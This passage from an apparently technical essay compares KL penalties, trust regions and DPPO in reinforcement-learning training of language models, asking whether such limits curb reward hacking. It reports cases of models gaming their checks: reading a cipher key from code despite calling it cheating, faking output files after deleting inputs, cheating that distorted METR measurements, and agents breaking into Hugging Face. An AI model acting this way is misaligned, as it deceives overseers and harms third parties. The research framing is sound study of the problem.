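| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | β = 0.001, reference replaced every 400 steps | Clip on each token's probability ratio |
| DAPO (2025) | None | Ratio clip with a raised upper limit |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (2025) | None | Ratio clip |
| GLM-5 (2026) | None in reasoning training | Ratio clip, and a mask for mismatched tokens |
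| Kimi K3 (2026) | None, according to Lambert | Permitted range for the log of the ratio |
| TMax (2026) | None | Mask based on total variation distance |

The closed laboratories do not publish the equivalent settings. OpenAI disclosed its KL coefficients for InstructGPT in 2022, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have released the coefficient or reference policy for any current frontier model. Public knowledge of current practice therefore comes from open models, most of them Chinese.

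### What the newer limits protect against

All six recipes use some form of trust region, which addresses a different problem from a wrong reward.

Large training systems use one program to generate outputs and another to compute updates. Even with identical weights, the two can give a token different probabilities because of small numerical differences. Developers also reuse each batch of outputs for several updates, and on long tasks they may update the weights before the model has finished generating an output. In each case, the outputs come from a policy that differs from the one being trained.

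These differences can ruin a training run even when the reward is sound. For each token, GLM-5 attends only to the 2,048 earlier tokens it selects as most relevant. Selection code that could return different results for the same input made performance fall drastically within a few training steps. The developers fixed this without changing the reward by using slightly slower code that always returned the same result. They also discard any token whose probability in the training program is less than half or more than twice its probability in the generating program.

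Ivison and colleagues found that instability increased once a task took more than ten turns, and did not appear in pilot experiments with fewer than five. They reduced it by computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, sampling 32 attempts per task, and replacing GRPO with divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO).

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents DPPO, which is designed to correct a fault in PPO's usual ratio clip. Suppose an update raises a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001. The ratio is 100, so PPO clips the update, although it moves only about a tenth of a percentage point of probability. If another token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which can pass a clip set at 0.8 even though 19 percentage points have moved to other tokens.

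DPPO limits the amount of probability that moves. In the version that Ivison and colleagues used, the limit applies to

| π(token) − μ(token) |

where μ is the policy that generated the sample. They set it at 0.1, which allows the first change above and restricts the second. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) adds that the rule removes a token's learning signal only if the policy is already outside the limit and the update would push it further out.

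Qi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much an update improves the true average of the reward in use. From the improvement estimated on the old samples, the bound subtracts

2 · ξ · T · (T − 1) · D²

where ξ is the largest possible reward, T the number of tokens, and D the largest total variation distance at any token. With a maximum reward of 1, a response of 1,000 tokens and D = 0.1, it subtracts almost 20,000, which leaves no guarantee at all. Another of their bounds, based on average divergence, is tighter for long responses. The case for DPPO at practical settings is mainly experimental. Qi and colleagues found it more stable and efficient than GRPO on competition mathematics, and Ivison and colleagues found that it seemed to limit the extent of collapse.

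DPPO offers no lasting protection from reward hacking, because its limit moves with the policy. It may let a rare hack spread faster than ratio clipping would. Under a clip that allows a ratio of 1.28, a token needs at least 37 rounds of fresh samples to rise from one in 10,000 to 90%. Under a limit of 0.1 on the change in probability, it needs about nine. A useful but rare reasoning step can also spread faster, which is one of DPPO's attractions.

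Another way to anchor training to a recent policy appears in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), which analyses a loss associated with the Kimi models. For a sampled output, the loss is

( (1/η) · log( π / π_t ) − r + b )²

where π_t is the current policy, r the reward, b a baseline for the prompt, and η a constant that sets the size of the step. With the right baseline, the loss reaches zero when every output's probability has grown by a factor of exp(ηr), before rescaling. This is the solution to the penalised objective with β = 1/η and π_t as the reference, so successive rounds compound just as reference resets do.

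*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) keeps an explicit KL term but measures it from an exponential moving average of the policy's weights. If each step moves the average 1% of the way to the current weights, the average trails the policy by roughly 100 steps. The KL term restrains sudden changes more than a trust region around the latest samples does, but does not limit slow drift.

### Four predictions

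The critics and the defenders of conservative optimisation expect different things from further training.

| Question | Critics expect | Defenders expect |
|---|---|---|
| Do penalties vanish as training grows? | Yes, whatever the source of the reward | Only where checks are nearly exact; elsewhere developers keep a penalty or find another restraint |
| Do gains concentrate where checks are exact? | Not necessarily; gains depend on how far the policy may move | Yes, because other rewards fail under strong optimisation |
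| Does hacking rise with training? | It can, but better rewards will contain it | Yes, as long as the reward has errors left to exploit |
| Does β change hacking within the range that still allows learning? | No; a β that prevents hacking also prevents learning | Yes; some values reduce hacking at an acceptable cost |

Two confounds affect every comparison of these predictions with the record. Developers mostly dropped the penalty while training against verifiers, so their success provides little evidence about learned reward models. When a deployed model hacks its reward, outsiders do not know how it was trained and have no otherwise identical model trained with a stronger penalty for comparison, so the hacking does not show that a penalty would have prevented it.

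### Whether penalties vanish as training grows

The published recipes broadly fit the critics' first prediction. DeepSeek's KL penalty was already negligible in 2025, and the 2026 recipes have none in their reasoning or agent training. The GLM-5 developers removed it to speed up improvement, the motive critics would predict. Lambert shows a 7-billion-parameter model trained for about a million episodes without the penalty (β = 0). Its reward climbed while its KL divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he considers healthy.

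However, longer training does not go with a weaker penalty in these examples. R1-Zero kept a nominal penalty for 10,400 steps. NVIDIA kept an even smaller one throughout its prolonged training with resets, because the penalty made the run more stable. Ivison and colleagues dropped theirs for runs of only 500 steps. These projects differ in task, reward and year, so the trend could reflect confidence in verifiers or changing fashion as much as the amount of optimisation.

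The defenders' version also fits the evidence. DeepSeek trained for thousands of steps on rule-based rewards but used preference rewards for only 400, and the GLM-5 developers spread the risk across several kinds of reward. Both limited the damage from learned rewards without relying on a strong KL penalty. This supports the claim that some restraint is needed, but not that it has to come from keeping the policy close to a reference.

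The critics' prediction would be wrong if a developer did a very long training run with and without a fixed-reference penalty strong enough to matter, and the penalised run produced the more capable model. The defenders' prediction would be wrong if a developer trained for thousands of steps against a single learned reward, without a penalty, early stopping or retraining, and human judges found that quality kept improving. None of the published recipes reports either experiment.

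### Whether gains concentrate where checks are exact

DeepSeek's large gains in mathematics came from exact answer checks, and the GLM-5 developers report steady, significant gains in all four areas of their reasoning training. Gains appear concentrated in checkable tasks partly because developers train most on those tasks and measure progress on benchmarks built from similar ones. They would appear concentrated there even if learned rewards worked equally well.

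The terminal project gives a better test because many of its verifiers were poor. Ivison and colleagues first trained on about 14,600 generated tasks and later had a language model review the tasks' verifiers and starting files. It classified 76.4% of the verifiers as too weak to confirm that the model had completed the task. Another 10.9% of tasks gave away the answer or the tests in their starting files. Only 7.7% of tasks had no detected problem.

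Training on the unrepaired tasks still improved a 9-billion-parameter model, from 41.9% to 57.2% on a separate terminal benchmark and from 44.0% to 53.5% on a benchmark of software bug fixes. In the same terminal setting, its accuracy on AIME mathematics problems rose from 73.3% to 91.1%. These benchmarks have their own checks, so the gains cannot come only from exploiting the weak verifiers in training.

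The researchers repaired most of the tasks, discarded others, and trained again. The terminal score rose from 49.4% to 65.6%, a gain of 16.2 points, compared with 15.3 points before the repairs. But they had also changed the software that ran the tasks, so comparing the two gains doesn't isolate the effect of the repairs. The software change may also explain why the untrained model scored higher the second time. They cite other work in which repairing and filtering training tasks improved performance.

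These results count against a strict version of the defenders' prediction, in which useful gains require exact checks. A weak verifier still favours honest work if honest attempts pass more often than careless ones and the policy has not found a way to exploit the verifier. But the runs lasted only 500 steps, and a longer run would give the policy more chances to find one. If gains on independent benchmarks continued for many thousands of steps with verifiers this weak, that would be stronger evidence against the defenders. The critics' view would be undermined if unpenalised training on poorly checked work regularly peaked early while a penalised run from the same starting point went on to do better.

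### Whether hacking rises with training

Hacking rises with training in many controlled experiments, including those that use preference models, written marking criteria or tests the model can rewrite. DeepSeek's decision to limit preference rewards to 400 steps suggests the same happens at larger scale. Evidence about other frontier models comes mainly from evaluations after training, which cannot show how the rate of hacking changed during training.

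Ivison and colleagues looked briefly for hacking in their trained 9-billion-parameter model and found two clear cases. In one, the model read the key from a cipher's own code instead of breaking the cipher as it was supposed to. Its written reasoning described this as cheating, but the model submitted the answer anyway. In the other, the model accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, made placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the expected results by hand. The benchmark scored both attempts zero. The researchers do not report a similar search of the model before training, so these cases do not show that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour.

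Cheating has also made a leading closed model's capability hard to measure. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimates differ depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider them robust. The scoring rule would have made little difference if cheating had been rare.

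In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Defenders of conservative optimisation fear this kind of behaviour from strong optimisation, but the agents' apparent motive does not show what caused the behaviour. It could have come from reinforcement learning, from imitating text about tests, or from how the evaluation presented its goal.

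Both cases weaken the argument that greater capability alone eliminates hacking. They do not refute the critics' more careful claim that developers can contain hacking by improving the reward. That claim would be wrong if developers kept fixing the flaws they found and independent audits still showed hacking becoming more common with each increase in training. The defenders' prediction would fail if hacking did not increase over a long training run in which the model could reach known flaws in the reward and nobody fixed them.

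### Whether β changes hacking while learning continues

The frontier recipes provide almost no evidence on this question. Ivison and colleagues report how a small penalty affected collapse and reward, but not hacking. DeepSeek gives one value of β and no comparison. In the controlled tests, penalties in the usual range did not stop either a hack that the reference model already produced or one that fooled a non-reasoning judge.

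The penalised solution shows when a useful range of β should exist. Suppose the reference solves a problem honestly once in 1,000 attempts, and the developer wants an honest success rate of about 50%. If an honest solution gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0, β can be at most about 0.145. The developer also wants at most one hack per 100 honest solutions. The table shows the minimum β that achieves this for different reference hack rates and hack rewards.

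| Hacks under the reference | Reward for a hack | β needed to limit hacking | Range that also allows learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1.5 | At least 0.054 | 0.054 to 0.145 |
| 1 in a million | 1.5 | At least 0.217 | None |
| 1 in a million | 1.1 | At least 0.043 | 0.043 to 0.145 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | No value is enough | None |

In the last row, the reference policy already produces one hack for every ten honest solutions, and no penalty can improve that ratio. In the second row, any β that limits hacking also keeps the model from learning to solve the problem. The critics' prediction holds in both of these rows, and the defenders' holds in the other two, where hacks are much rarer than honest solutions or only slightly better rewarded.

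DeepSeek's β of 0.001 and NVIDIA's 0.0001 are far below the useful ranges in this example. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a hack's odds relative to an honest solution by exp(100), so the penalty has practically no effect. Reward rescaling and incomplete training make the exact thresholds unreliable for real runs, but they are unlikely to close a gap this large. The success of these recipes therefore doesn't show that a penalty is useless against hacking, because none of them used one strong enough to test that.

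A direct test would start from a model that rarely hacks and raise β in steps from zero until learning stopped, measuring hacks and honest solutions separately at each step. If the hacking rate hardly changed until learning stopped, the defenders' prediction would fail for that task. If some value of β removed most of the hacking and kept most of the honest gain, the critics' prediction would fail. Although the penalty applied only to the prompt is a different kind of restraint, it came close to achieving this on three tasks.

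OpenAI's September 2026 proposal of safety cases for training could give laboratories a reason to run such tests. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. For a reinforcement learning run, that evidence could include the starting model's hacking rate, how that rate changes with β, and how far the policy may move before someone checks it again.
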